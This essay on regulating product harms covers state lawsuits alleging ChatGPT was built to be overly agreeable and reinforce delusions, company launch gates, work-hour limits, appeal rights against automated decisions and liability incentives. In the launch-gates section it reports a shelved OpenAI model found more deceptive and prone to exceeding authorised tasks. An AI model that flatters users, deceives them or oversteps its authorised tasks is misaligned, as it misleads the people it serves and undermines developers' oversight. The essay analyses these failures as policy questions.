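On 14 October 2026 the attorneys general of Arkansas, Arizona, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI in their own state courts (Xinhua, *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks*, 2026). They allege that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be overly agreeable and to simulate compassion so that people would trust it and use it more. They also allege that ChatGPT can reinforce delusions and give dangerous medical advice, and that OpenAI misled consumers about its safety. They want penalties, damages and court orders changing how ChatGPT works. Some also want restrictions on developing self-improving AI models unless the developer can show that the models are aligned with human values.

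OpenAI says it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections", including parental controls and break reminders. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) notes that the attorneys general suing OpenAI are all Republicans except Arizona's, and that they are a much smaller group than the 42 who took part in the 2023 litigation against Meta.

Consumer protection law gives the states one large advantage over a bereaved family. To show deception, a state generally has to prove that the company's statements were misleading, and it doesn't need to prove that ChatGPT caused a particular death, which is the hardest part of the Raine case. It can also often seek a penalty for each violation. But a company can reduce this kind of liability by making fewer claims about safety, without changing the product, so the orders that the states want would matter more to users than the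 penalties.

### Launch gates

Lawsuits come after the harm, often years later. A launch gate is a test or judgement that can stop a release before it does harm, whatever the other metrics show. After OpenAI withdrew its flattering GPT-4o update in 2025, it promised to block launches based on "proxy measurements or qualitative signals" even when A/B tests looked good. It also said it would treat deception, unreliability and personality problems as possible reasons to stop a release. Until then, the tests that could block a launch had focused mostly on harm by malicious users, and OpenAI had used tests for deception mainly to track progress.

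A company that promises to listen to testers needs a rule for how many objections stop a release. Suppose ten testers work independently, and each has a 30% chance of noticing a certain fault and a 5% chance of objecting to a version that is fine. If one objection is enough, the company stops 97% of faulty versions but also 40% of good ones. If it requires two, it stops 85% of faulty versions and about 9% of good ones. A company that sets the rule after seeing encouraging user numbers will be tempted to require a third objection. The rule also fails if testers can't notice the fault, as they probably couldn't if the chatbot misbehaved only with the most gullible 2% of users.

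Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026) says that OpenAI has since shelved a major release, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model had fallen short of company standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to authorised tasks.

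This is good evidence that OpenAI will delay an important product because of how it behaves. It is weaker evidence that OpenAI will keep its promise of May 2025, because Astra failed formal tests and the promise also covers cases in which a few experienced people feel uneasy although every metric looks good. Most business customers would not want a model that deceives people and exceeds its instructions, so OpenAI also had a commercial reason to hold it back. A harder test would be a chatbot that most users love and that harms two in a thousand. If OpenAI has released models despite its testers' objections, outsiders would have little chance of knowing. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

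OpenAI also sets its own standards and can lower them. A drug company can't do that, because a regulator decides whether its evidence is good enough. In 1960 and 1961 Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the US Food and Drug Administration, repeatedly refused to approve the sedative thalidomide without better evidence of its safety. She didn't have to prove that it was dangerous, because the burden of proof was on the company. In countries that had allowed the drug, it caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies.

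### Limits on hours and pace

A binding limit doesn't depend on anyone's judgement about a particular release, but people can often satisfy the limit without reducing the harm. American truck drivers have long had legal limits on their working hours, and since late 2017 most have had to record their time on an electronic device whose records are hard to falsify. Scott, Balthrop and Miller (2021), in *Unintended responses to IT-enabled monitoring*, found that drivers complied with the limits much better afterwards, but that crashes didn't fall. Drivers at small firms also committed more unsafe driving offences such as speeding. The multitask model predicts something like this, because customers still wanted their deliveries on time and drivers who couldn't work longer could speed instead.

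China provides a closer comparison with Meta's two-hour cap. In 2019 it limited under-18s to 90 minutes of online games on most days. Zendle, Flick and colleagues examined about 7 billion hours of play in *No evidence that Chinese playtime mandates reduced heavy gaming in one segment of the video games industry* (2023), and found no evidence that heavy play became less common. But their data did not identify players' ages, so the average across all players could have hidden a real fall among children. Children may also have played on adults' accounts, which is why the age checks in Meta's settlement matter.

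A California law in force since January 2022 bars employers from setting warehouse quotas that prevent workers from taking breaks, going to the toilet or following safety rules. Employers must also describe each quota to workers in writing. In 2024 the state fined Amazon $5.9 million for 59,017 violations at two warehouses, or $100 for each. Amazon appealed, saying that it doesn't use fixed quotas but compares workers' performance with that of their colleagues over time.

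The fine was for failing to tell workers about quotas, so it doesn't show that the work was too fast or that anyone slowed down. The law also sets no maximum number of items an hour, whereas Amazon's own Elderwand team calculated a limit of 1,940 picks a shift. Nobody seems to have published a convincing estimate of the law's effect on injuries. Researchers could compare California with states that have no such law, but they would have to allow for the company-wide changes Amazon made during the same years.

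### The right to contest a decision

Some laws give individuals a way to challenge a decision made by software. European data protection law restricts fully automated decisions with serious effects. Where it allows them, people can usually contest a decision and ask for a human to review it. In the United States, Medicare Advantage insurers must base decisions about care on the individual patient's circumstances. Since January 2025, California has required a doctor or another qualified clinician to make any decision that care is medically unnecessary.

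It is hard to tell whether these rules reduce wrongful denials. The American appeal figures don't separate decisions that software influenced from the rest.

Requiring a human decision may also achieve very little. In 2023 the news organisation ProPublica reported that doctors at the insurer Cigna had denied more than 300,000 claims in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna said that the process covered routine, inexpensive tests and that patients had already received the care. Still, a doctor can't consider a patient's circumstances in 1.2 seconds. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022) reviews 41 such policies and concludes that people are mostly unable to perform the required oversight.

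A challenge by one person can sometimes end a whole system. In 2019 Madeleine Masterton, a nurse, challenged her Robodebt in Australia's Federal Court, and the government dropped the debt before the court could rule on how it was calculated. The government dropped Deanna Amato's debt too, but her case went ahead, and that November the government conceded that her debt was unlawful. The same month, it stopped raising debts based on income averaging alone.

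Tribunal rulings had not stopped Robodebt, but a Federal Court decision would affect everyone in the same position. The two women who sued also had free lawyers from Victoria Legal Aid. Without such a challenge, an agency will find it easier to quietly cancel the debts of people who fight back than to correct its method. One remedy is to make every successful challenge trigger a review of similar decisions, including those that nobody appealed.

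### Why a company might prefer not to know

Liability can discourage the research that would reveal a harm. In the example with 5,000 victims, suppose an internal study would uncover the harm and, if shown to a jury, raise the share of victims who win from 2% to 10%. If the firm runs the study, it expects to pay $500 million in damages if it does nothing, so it buys the $300 million safeguard. Without the study, it expects to pay $100 million in damages. The study therefore costs the firm $200 million, plus the researchers' wages, even though it would make society $4.7 billion better off.

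Juries may discourage companies from weighing the cost of a safety improvement against the lives it would save. *Corporate Risk Analysis* (Viscusi, 2000) describes experiments in which mock jurors tended to punish a company more heavily if it had done so. Jurors may reasonably dislike a company that calculated the deaths and went ahead, but a company that never did the calculation could be just as dangerous.

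Companies can also do the research and try to keep it out of court. Communications with a lawyer for legal advice are generally privileged, so opponents can't use them as evidence. Law360's *Meta Flaunts 'Abuse' Of Atty-Client Privilege, Judge Told* reports that a federal judge ordered Meta to recheck its claims of privilege over 300 documents. The plaintiffs' lawyers had alleged a "culture of privilege abuse" and pointed to Instagram hats embroidered with "a/c priv", the usual shorthand for withheld documents. The hats may have been a joke, and the order is not a finding of abuse. Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms* reports that the judge had already raised concerns at the settlement hearing about how Meta handled privilege. Privilege also affects the settlement's auditor, who has access only to nonprivileged material and may never see a study of teenagers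 if Meta labels it as legal advice.

The most direct approach is to hold a company as liable for harms it should have discovered as for harms it knew about. The US Consumer Product Safety Commission treats a company as knowing whatever it would have learned from a reasonable investigation. If courts did the same in the example, the firm would expect to pay $500 million whether or not it did the study, so it would do better to look for the harm and fix it. American regulators can also order a drug company to study a suspected risk after a medicine has gone on sale. Both approaches require someone to decide what a reasonable company would have investigated, which is easier for a known side effect than for a new kind of chatbot.

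Another answer is to protect the research from disclosure. In 2005 Congress made the reports that hospitals send to patient safety organisations largely confidential, but left patients' medical records available to the courts. This encourages staff to describe mistakes candidly. However, a similar protection for Meta might have kept Bejar's survey from the jury. Such protection would make sense only if the company had to act on what its research found.

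When outside researchers can get a company's data, the company no longer decides whether a harm is investigated. The EU's Digital Services Act lets approved researchers apply for internal data from the largest platforms. Privacy is a serious objection. Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, obtained data on millions of Facebook users through an app that an academic had built, and Meta's settlement also resolves claims about this. Secure facilities and limits on what researchers can copy reduce the privacy risk. Researchers can still analyse only the data a platform holds.

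### Could liability keep useful products away?

Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm its product causes even if it took every reasonable precaution. This avoids arguments about what the company knew, but it can drive good products off the market. Suppose a medical chatbot is worth $2 billion to its users, causes $500 million of unavoidable harm, and earns its maker $200 million. The public is $1.5 billion better off with it. But if the maker has to pay for all the harm, it loses $300 million and will withdraw the chatbot unless it can charge users more.

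There is some evidence that the threat of liability can discourage safe products as well as dangerous ones. Around 1990, lawsuits over faulty jaw implants made suppliers of implant materials fear that they would be liable too, and some stopped selling to implant makers. *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?* (Galasso and Luo, 2022) found that patenting of new implants then fell by about a third compared with other medical devices. Some of the missing implants might have been dangerous, but probably not all of them were.

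A negligence rule is gentler, because a company pays only if it failed to take reasonable care. The firm that refused to spend $300 million to prevent $5 billion of harm would be liable, but the maker of the medical chatbot would not, so the people the chatbot hurt would get nothing. The court would also need to know which safeguards the company could have used, which again gives the company a reason not to find out.

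Lawsuits had driven several manufacturers of childhood vaccines out of the US market by the mid-1980s, so in 1986 Congress created a fund that compensates people for certain vaccine injuries without requiring them to prove fault. A tax on each dose pays for the fund, at 75 cents for each disease the dose protects against. The fund keeps vaccines available and helps people who would probably lose in court. But the tax is the same however safe the vaccine is, so it gives manufacturers no incentive to prevent injuries, and regulators have to supply that pressure.
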